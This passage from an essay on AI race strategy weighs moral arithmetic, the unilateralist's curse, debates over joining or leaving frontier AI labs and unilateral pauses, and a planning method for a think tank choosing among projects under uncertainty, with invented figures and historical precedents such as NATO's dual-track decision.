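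The philosopher Derek Parfit argued against the second method in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter on "mistakes in moral mathematics". In his example, four people standing on a platform can lift a hundred trapped miners to safety. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself, in which case a fifth person would take your place. Your share of the first rescue is 25 lives, which looks better than ten. But if you go elsewhere, a hundred and ten people live instead of a hundred.

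Parfit thought it was also a mistake to look only at one's own marginal effect. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither shot makes a difference, but the two people together murder him. Safety programmes could do harm in the same way. Suppose the rival will race if it sees ten or more programmes, and sixteen groups each announce one. Each group can correctly say that the race would have happened without its programme. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it alone harms nobody.

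The third method takes the whole set into account, but it gave a poor result for the ninth group because it allowed only for every group going ahead or none. A better rule for nine groups would be for each to go ahead with a one-in-three chance. On average three would start, and the expected gain would be about 0.46 points, close to the best possible. It would be better still if the groups agreed on which three should go ahead.

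The dispute over Newcomb's problem is partly about whether a person should reason this way without any agreement. A causal decision theorist will object that one group's choice doesn't make the others choose the same. The objection is weaker for people who influence many others. A career adviser with a thousand readers, or a funder whose grants other funders copy, causes many decisions and should consider their total effect. A reader of the advice can use the marginal effect, but has to guess correctly how many other readers will follow the advice. If sixteen groups each assume that no other group will make the bet, each expects to gain 0.41 points, but together they lose 0.16.

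### Public acts that one group can take alone

Counting correctly doesn't help if the most optimistic group decides for everyone. Any one group can publish an alarming forecast, announce a crash programme or found a new AI company without the others' agreement. Even if every group means well, the one that most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to act. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

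Suppose publishing something would have a value of −1 on some scale, and each group's estimate of that value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single group has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that publication would do good. If five groups judge independently and any of them can publish, the chance that at least one does is 58%. With ten groups, it is 82%.

The five groups could decide by majority vote, which would approve the harmful publication only 3% of the time. Requiring everyone to agree would block harmful publications even more often, but it would also block good ones. If publication were worth +1 instead, all five groups would approve it only 42% of the time, while a majority would approve it 97% of the time.

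These figures assume independent errors, but people who have read the same essays and worked for the same employers tend to make the same mistakes. Shared errors weaken the curse, because ten groups are no longer ten separate chances to be wrong. They also make a vote a weaker protection. Waiting for a majority can silence someone who knows more than the rest, such as an employee who has seen a dangerous test result. That person should at least ask whether others have seen the same evidence and kept quiet, and why.

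### Whether to work at a leading developer

The same ways of counting underlie a dispute that grew heated in autumn 2026 over whether people who fear advanced AI should help the leading companies make it safer.

The usual case for taking such a job is that the person is replaceable. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues that plenty of talented engineers want to work at these companies, so a safety researcher who refuses will not slow them down at all. In Halberstadt's view, someone equally able will take the post, but won't care about human extinction and will concentrate on getting the current model ready for sale. Halberstadt recommends that people who do join announce publicly, before they start, what would make them resign.

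A commenter on the essay drew the opposite conclusion from the same argument. If someone equally good would fill the post, the commenter reasoned, a person who worries about extinction is free to do work that nobody else would do, such as at the evaluation group METR, which is short of staff. Parfit's advice about the miners is the same. The commenter also doubted that the companies find replacements so easily, because some of these posts stay empty. Halberstadt replied that the essay's advice was for people whose alternative is an ordinary software job, and that anyone with a better safety job elsewhere should keep it.

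Invented numbers show how one researcher and a hundred researchers can get different answers.

| Who does what | Good done | Harm from speeding up AI | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-minded researcher at the company | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| Replacement at the company | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Safety-minded researcher at an outside group | 5 | 0 | +5 |

If the company is certain to find a replacement, a researcher who takes the job adds 4. One who goes elsewhere adds 5, but the replacement subtracts 2, for a total of 3, so taking the job is better. If a hundred researchers face this choice together and all join, the total is 400. If they all refuse, the total is 500 minus 2 for every post the company fills, which is more than 400 if it fills fewer than half of them. Each researcher can therefore be right that refusing alone would do less good than joining, even when refusing together would do more.

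The outside groups would also have to find useful work for a hundred people. If the average value of an outside job fell from 5 to 4 as the groups filled up, refusing together would never be better than joining together. Funding for outside work is therefore an important part of any call to leave.

Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped to create modern AI, made such a call on 8 October in an open letter in *Transformer*. He accepted real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argued that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with making the next model easier to ship. People who left could go to LawZero, his nonprofit in Montreal, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

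Bengio quoted Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic a month earlier. Coxon described colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was to make their own work as safe as possible. Each was estimating the effect of their own choice while assuming that everyone else's behaviour would stay the same. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR shortly before Coxon resigned, describes the same dilemma in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). Benton writes that many former colleagues are terrified of what they are building, but expect less conscientious people to replace them if they stop.

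Resignations also serve as warnings, which may not lose value as more people leave. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that earlier resignations had brought similar warnings, but that this time key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the concern. Halberstadt also thinks resignations have more influence when employees coordinate them. In 2023, OpenAI's staff got their chief executive back by jointly threatening to leave. If the tenth resignation has more effect than the first, an employee who considers only the effect of resigning alone will stay too long.

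The field may lean too far towards working with AI companies even if everyone in it chooses sensibly. Douglas (2026) argues in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* that a good strategy would mix working with the companies and putting public pressure on them. But nobody allocates people between the two. People choose according to what helps their own careers, and junior researchers who may want a job at a leading company hesitate to criticise it. Douglas adds that Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder, has never directly funded campaigns for a pause. If he is right, the situation resembles the example with nine groups. Working with the companies may do good overall, but the next person would do more good by putting public pressure on them.

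### Stopping alone or together

The blogger Scott Alexander gave the main reply to such calls in an essay against "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA), his name for the view that safety-minded employees should quit, and safety-minded companies and countries should stop, whatever their rivals do. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his argument. Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. Without one, he argues, the chances of a good outcome depend largely on whether the leading companies take the danger seriously, and a campaign that persuades exactly the people who do to leave lowers those chances.

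Mowshowitz accepts that Alexander's claim would be true if everyone followed the advice, but not that it settles what the next person should do. A few more departures could raise awareness without emptying any company's safety team, so it isn't obvious whether one more would do good or harm. Both could be right, because Alexander is judging the total effect of many departures and Mowshowitz the effect of one more.

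Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He holds that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. A company that races because it trusts itself more than its rivals fails this test, because the rivals can reason the same way. According to Bengio's letter, each American company claims to be the only one that would use superintelligence morally. Buterin's rule goes further than choosing for everyone who reasons alike, since it applies even if restraint influences nobody.

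In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says he too wants a bargain first. He would prefer a mutual pause that includes governments, followed by a pause among the most safety-minded companies, and he accepts that the companies might fail to arrange one. So he and Buterin disagree mainly about what a company should do if bargaining fails, when a rule that would be good for everyone may harm the only company that follows it.

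A company could limit that loss. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a company stop its research on new capabilities on its own terms, move the staff to safety and products, and resume if nobody follows. It would lose some of its lead but keep its staff. Alexander's objections apply much less to this kind of pause. Irving also doubts that a promise to pause if others do would be easier to obtain, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do.

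In July 2026, employees tried to escape the dilemma themselves with a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures the day after publication, and Willison gives 1,324.

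For someone who thinks that stopping alone is useless, signing makes sense in a way that quitting doesn't. Signing requires little sacrifice, doesn't weaken one company relative to another, and makes it more likely that all the companies could slow down together. It also lets employees see how many others share their fears, which they would otherwise have to guess.

But signing required little, so the signatures are weaker evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the race, complained that the text played down the danger. He thought phrases such as "emerging risks" let readers imagine ordinary security problems while signatories had human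 extinction in mind.

An early count that Mowshowitz reproduces compares the signatures with each company's staff on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The shares understate support among researchers, because the totals include people in sales, law and other departments, and many senior scientists signed. But they suggest that a call to resign would affect the companies unevenly. If one in five signatories at each company left, Anthropic would lose about 2% of its staff and Google about 0.4%, so the company whose employees worry most would be weakened most, as Alexander fears. Employees could avoid this by pledging to leave only if a set proportion at every company did. The companies have less freedom to make a similar pledge because, as Benton points out, agreeing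 with each other to hold back could currently expose them to antitrust lawsuits.

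## Choosing and monitoring a bet under uncertainty

Planners usually have to act before they know how rivals will respond or how many other groups will make the same bet. A rough range for the shift in the scenario's odds may still be enough to choose sensibly, because the decision often depends only on whether that shift exceeds a threshold.

### The procedure

1. List the scenarios, and give each one the probability and value it would have if the planner did nothing.
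2. Estimate how much the action would improve or worsen the outcome in each scenario, supposing that scenario has already come about.
3. Calculate the break-even shift by dividing the probability-weighted improvement by the gap in value that remains between the hard scenario and the alternative.
4. Ask who would notice the action and what they might do, and turn the answers into a plausible range for the real shift.
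5. If the range reaches the break-even shift, look for a version of the action that keeps most of the benefit but provokes less reaction.
6. Choose signs that would show the shift is worse than expected, and decide in advance how to respond to them.

The last two steps have precedents in military planning. Around the end of the Cold War, RAND developed a method for the US Army in which planners start from the assumptions behind a plan and consider how each could fail. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) distinguishes shaping actions, which are meant to prevent or cause such a failure, from hedging actions, which prepare for it. A crash programme of safety work meant as a hedge against a race can also shape the future if rivals see it and react.

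### Three options for a think tank

In this invented case, a think tank puts the chance of a race between two states at 30%. As in the earlier examples, the chance of a good outcome is 40% in a race and 80% without one. The think tank can afford one project. It could publish a report that a race is under way, prepare an emergency plan privately with a few officials, or fund research on ways to verify agreements, such as checking what a data centre is doing.

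| Project | Improvement in a race | Change in the chance of a race | Break-even shift | Total gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the report | +0.02 | −1 to +4 points | 1.6 points | −0.92 to +0.98 |
| Prepare privately | +0.015 | 0 to +0.5 points | 1.2 points | +0.26 to +0.45 |
| Fund verification research | +0.005 | −1.5 to 0 points | 0.4 points | +0.15 to +0.74 |

The report would reach the most people, so it would do the most to get companies and officials ready. As with the crash programme, that improvement adds 0.6 points, and each one-point rise in the probability of a race subtracts 0.38. The report would therefore produce a net gain of 0.98 points if it frightened governments into negotiating and cut the chance of a race by 1 point, but a net loss of 0.92 if it frightened them into racing and raised that chance by 4 points.

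Few people would see the private plan, so it would help less but also provoke less. The research would do little good once a race had begun, but it could make an agreement possible. In Gan's example of a pause between two countries, doubling the cost of monitoring would rule out cooperation from the start, so whether the countries reach an agreement could depend on making inspection cheaper.

Only the report's range includes its break-even shift. The other two projects are better than doing nothing throughout their ranges. Leverage weighting would still rank the report first, because it counts only the improvement in a race: 0.6 points for the report, 0.45 for the plan and 0.15 for the research. At the middle of each range, the total gains are 0.03 points for the report, 0.35 for the plan and 0.45 for the research, which reverses the ranking.

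### Choosing when only the range is known

Taking the midpoint of a range assumes that the shift is as likely to be above it as below it, and the think tank may have no grounds for that. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that planners can choose reasonably without first accepting one of several theories that fit the evidence equally well. They still need a rule for comparing ranges, and different rules can lead to different choices.

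| Rule | Report | Private plan | Research | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value (middle of range) | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.45 | Research |
| Best worst case | −0.92 | 0.26 | 0.15 | Private plan |
| Smallest possible regret | 1.66 | 0.72 | 0.83 | Private plan |

The worst-case rule, called maximin, suits an organisation that cares most about avoiding harm. It gives no weight to possible benefits, including the 0.74 points the research could gain.

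Regret is how much less a project achieves than the best available project would have achieved in the same circumstances. If the think tank prepared privately and gained 0.26 points when the report would have gained 0.98, its regret would be 0.72 points. The minimax-regret rule is to choose the project whose largest possible regret is smallest. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) applies this rule to medical treatment and notes that it avoids the extreme pessimism of maximin.

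Oddly, though, the rule's choice changes to the research if the director rules out the report, which none of the rules would choose anyway. The largest regret then falls to 0.30 for the research and just under 0.5 for the private plan. The think tank could also diversify, which Manski discusses as a response to this kind of uncertainty. Spending 60% of the money on research and 40% on the plan would cut the largest regret to about 0.19. That works only if part of a project achieves part of its benefit, and an incomplete emergency plan may be useless.

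Expected value is more helpful for deciding what to investigate. If the private plan gains 0.35 points, the research beats it only if it lowers the chance of a race by more than about half a point. The think tank could ask diplomats whether a lack of inspection methods is what prevents an agreement, because better methods will achieve little if the two governments don't want one.

### Buying information first

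Like a forecaster, the think tank could test the report before choosing, by showing officials a draft in confidence. Suppose the report is equally likely to lower the chance of a race by 1 point or raise it by 4. A perfect test would let the think tank publish in the first case and fund research in the second, for an average gain of 0.71 points. Without the test, its best choice is to fund the research, which gains 0.45 points, so the test is worth about 0.27 points.

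Real tests are sometimes wrong. If the test is right 80% of the time, an encouraging result raises the report's expected gain to 0.60 points, which still justifies publishing, but the test is now worth only 0.08 points. If it is right less than about 72% of the time, it is worth nothing, because the think tank should fund the research whatever the result.

Testing also takes time. The 80% test is worth a delay only if the delay reduces the chosen project's value by less than about 15%. Ord warns in the Forethought essay against waiting for uncertainty about timelines to resolve, because it probably won't until events are upon us and only the bluntest responses remain. A short test with a definite end doesn't require such an open-ended wait, and the think tank could begin the research while the officials read the draft.

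### Errors in the estimates

The think tank's range for verification research, −1.5 to 0, includes only favourable shifts, which is a common error. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes how joint safety work could backfire by advancing AI capabilities in general, helping one rival more than the other, or revealing weaknesses. For example, researchers who study how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure may need to know a lot about that infrastructure. If verification research could raise the chance of a race by half a point, its worst case would be a loss of about 0.05 points instead of a gain of 0.15.

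An estimate can also leave out harm in the easier scenario. Khlaaf and West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that people already use talk of an AI arms race to justify abandoning safety standards that date from the Cold War. Suppose the report encouraged this and lowered the value of the world without a race by only 0.01. Because that world is more likely, the loss would be about 0.7 points, more than the report gains by helping people prepare. Even the report's best case would fall from 0.98 points to 0.27.

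Double-counting is harder to spot. Suppose the report persuades governments to begin inspections that make a race less likely. The think tank records this as a 1-point fall in the chance of a race, but half of the 0.02 improvement it expects "in a race" also comes from races the inspections would prevent. Correcting this lowers the best case to 0.69 points. To avoid the error, the think tank should estimate the improvement assuming the race has already begun.

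Precise figures can make weak estimates look reliable. Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions. One form is "dueling certitudes", in which experts confidently make contradictory predictions from different assumptions. For example, one think tank might announce that a report would add 0 points to the chance of a race, and another that it would add 4. Publishing the range and the assumption behind each end would be more honest. A planner can still compare an uncertain effect with the break-even shift of 1.2 points, because it is often possible to tell that the effect is well below that without knowing whether it is 0.1 or 0.4.

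The opposite error is to refuse to act because any action might have unknown side effects, since inaction can have them too. Ord compares officials who act on whichever AI timeline they prefer to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Someone who objects to the private plan should therefore explain how it could plausibly raise the chance of a race by more than 1.2 points. The case for caution is stronger for the report, because once a government has read it, that knowledge can't be taken back.

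### Preparing without announcing

The simplest way to provoke less reaction is to keep preparation quiet. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a company that finds evidence of a dangerous capability in its own AI. Publishing the evidence lets others protect themselves, but it also hints to a rival that the company has made progress. Companies with a valuable lead lose the most if the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. The rival knows this, and in a wide range of cases it speeds up after some warnings but not others.

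Rewarding companies for publishing can then make the rival speed up more often. With one set of invented values in Ding's formulas, doubling the benefit of publishing raises the share of dangerous findings that companies publish from 6% to 12%. It also raises the chance that the rival speeds up after each warning from 25% to 50%. Together, these changes mean that warnings cause the rival to speed up four times as often. The larger reward would draw more advanced companies into publishing and make each warning a stronger hint of progress, but the rival's more frequent reactions deter some of them, so the rival's belief about the typical company that publishes a warning stays the same.

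Ding finds that a confidential channel can sharply reduce the rival's reaction to each public warning. If a company publishes only to prevent an accident that would also harm it, publishing lowers the overall risk of an accident, even if the rival speeds up. That guarantee may not hold when the publisher has other rewards, such as the donors and attention a think tank gains from an alarming report. The think tank's willingness to publish is therefore weaker evidence that publishing is safe.

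Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't correct a plan they haven't seen, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that secrecy makes it harder for the public to debate the dangers. A rival that learns of a hidden plan may also imagine something worse than the truth. Abiri argues that the mere belief that a rival is months from AGI could destabilise relations between states, because they would act on rumours. Companies can respond quickly to rumours too. According to Ding, OpenAI reported that within days of hearing that someone else had made a breakthrough, it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow.

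Suppose a leak of the think tank's plan would raise the chance of a race by 5 percentage points. The plan would then do more harm than good if its chance of leaking were above about 23%. The think tank could reduce the damage by stating the plan's purpose clearly and including nothing about exploiting a lead, so that the plan would reassure a rival who read it.

### Attaching conditions to preparation

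The think tank could instead finish the report but publish it only if a verified trigger shows that a race has begun, such as inspectors finding an undeclared training run. Suppose the trigger detects 70% of races and the report is just as useful when published later. The benefit then falls from 0.6 to 0.42 points. Suppose also that the trigger goes off by mistake in 5% of worlds without a race, and that publishing the report starts a race in a fifth of those cases. These false alarms reduce the benefit by 0.27 points, leaving a gain of about 0.15. Halving the number of false alarms would nearly double that gain.

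Governments that want to escalate only under certain conditions have the same difficulty choosing a trigger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals that base the trigger on the number of calculations needed to train a model. One would move development to an international laboratory above 10²³ calculations and ban it above 2.5 × 10²⁵, while another would set the threshold for the move at 10²⁴. A trigger based on what a model can do might match the danger better, but it would be hard to enforce because capabilities are hard to predict before training.

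A trigger also requires inspections, which can expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite researchers who consider this conflict between inspection and secrecy a main reason why arms control fails. They are more hopeful about limits on superintelligence, because its development would probably look different from most civilian AI work, and states could keep the training sites separate from computers that run military AI.

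A state that detects cheating must also be free to respond in time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms perhaps the closest precedent for an agreement to limit AI. It ran for 15 years and allowed either side to withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. In Gan's example, six months' notice would be too long after a two-year pause, because a cheating country could catch up in less time.

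Another approach is to pair preparation with an offer of restraint, as NATO did in December 1979. It decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe in response to new Soviet ones, but also said it would "halt, modify or reverse" the deployment in return for an arms control agreement (Lunn and Williams, 2019, *The Demise of the INF Treaty*). According to declassified documents in *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (Burr, 2009), a 1978 American study had compared this combination with deployment alone, arms control alone and a strengthened status quo, and found that the combination had the fewest serious drawbacks. But the study's estimate of how Moscow would respond left out the wider effect on US-Soviet relations.

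The Soviet leaders saw the decision as a threatening escalation, and according to Burr, some in Moscow felt it left them nothing to lose by invading Afghanistan. NATO began deploying the missiles in 1983. The Soviet Union then walked out of the arms talks, which did not resume until 1985, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. In 1987, the two sides signed a treaty eliminating this class of missile. The approach would have looked like a failure in 1984 and a success three years later. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 makes it hard to say how much the offer contributed to the success.

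British diplomats thought at the time that NATO had little to bargain with until it had missiles of its own, but they also feared that its members would use the talks as an excuse not to deploy any. A government that offers to cancel an AI programme it hasn't started would also have little to bargain with, but if it starts the programme first, it may already have alarmed its rival by the time it makes the offer.

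### Work that helps in several scenarios

Preparation is easier to justify if it is also useful when the hard scenario doesn't occur. If the think tank broadens its private plan to cover other AI emergencies, the improvement in a race falls from 0.015 to 0.01, but the world without a race improves by 0.005. With the odds unchanged, the gain rises from 0.45 points to 0.65, and the break-even shift rises from 1.2 points to about 1.6. However, a general plan may lack the details officials would need in a race.

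Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecasts Levin used, thinks that most work aimed at short timelines transfers fairly well to longer ones, while work aimed at long timelines tends to transfer less well to short ones. Greenblatt thinks people should consider the possible harm of short-timeline work, but that it usually isn't a big problem. One sceptic replied that AI companies such as Anthropic have justified joining the frontier by saying that powerful AI could come soon, and have then pushed the frontier forward.

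Greenblatt's view seems right for work that gives rivals little to react to and leaves behind useful knowledge or skills. Examples include testing current models for dangerous behaviour, developing ways to monitor them and writing emergency plans. In their Forethought note, MacAskill and Taylor similarly say that people who work directly on short timelines build a research community that can move on to other problems if AI takes longer.

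The view is less convincing for actions that change what others do or own, such as founding an AI company or restricting chip exports. Public warnings that name a date can also do harm if AI arrives later than that. In his Forethought essay, Ord points out that most people treat a forecast year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. People who warned that AI would arrive in 2027 might then have less influence in 2035, when their advice could matter more.

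Even harmless short-timeline work uses money and people. MacAskill and Taylor warn that some work for long timelines has to start now. A funder who spends everything on preparing for a 2027 scenario, expecting the results to transfer to later ones, may find in 2035 that nobody has trained the researchers or built the relationships in China that are needed by then.

### Signs to watch

Dewar and colleagues define a signpost as an event or threshold that shows that an assumption is becoming more likely, or less likely, to fail. It should be unambiguous and hard to fake. In one example, Shell was considering a natural gas platform that would cost billions of dollars. The investment depended partly on an informal European limit on imports of Soviet gas, which might disappear if relations improved. Shell's planners therefore identified people who might lead a Soviet reform movement, including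 Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. When Gorbachev took power and brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his adviser in 1985, Shell had a specific reason to think the limit might not last.

A good warning sign is much more likely to appear if the feared effect has occurred than if it hasn't. Suppose the think tank has prepared its private plan and sees a 20% chance that a rival state has learned of it and taken alarm. The rival then raises its AI budget. If it had a 90% chance of doing so if alarmed and a 60% chance otherwise, the chance that it is alarmed rises only from 20% to 27%. Suppose instead that a rival official criticises the plan in a speech, which has a 50% chance of happening if the state is alarmed and a 5% chance if it isn't. The chance of alarm then rises from 20% to 71%.

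The think tank should also agree on its responses before it starts. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that without shared signs and agreed responses, people in a crisis tend to freeze or improvise.

| Project | Sign that the shift is worse than expected | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| Published report | Officials cite it to demand faster development | Stop promoting it and publish a specific proposal for talks |
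| Private plan | A rival's officials refer to it | Release a summary that explains its defensive purpose |
| Verification research | A rival uses shared results to improve its own AI | Stop sharing those results and continue the rest |

As with a forecast, the think tank would have to check the report's accuracy and also watch what readers do, for example how governments change their budgets and how soon companies schedule their next training runs.

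If the research helped produce a pause, inspectors would need to keep measuring how long a cheating country would need to catch up. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs to both sides once that time falls below 6.9 months. The two governments could agree to review the agreement when the estimate fell to nine months, while they still had time to add inspections or extend their joint safety research.

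Dewar and colleagues also advise planners to decide who should watch each sign, because another organisation may be better placed to see it. A think tank can follow speeches and budgets but would need help to learn about a rival's secret data centres. Its staff may also be slow to admit that their project has backfired, so it could ask an outside analyst to review the signs every few months and tell the board directly if an agreed response is due.
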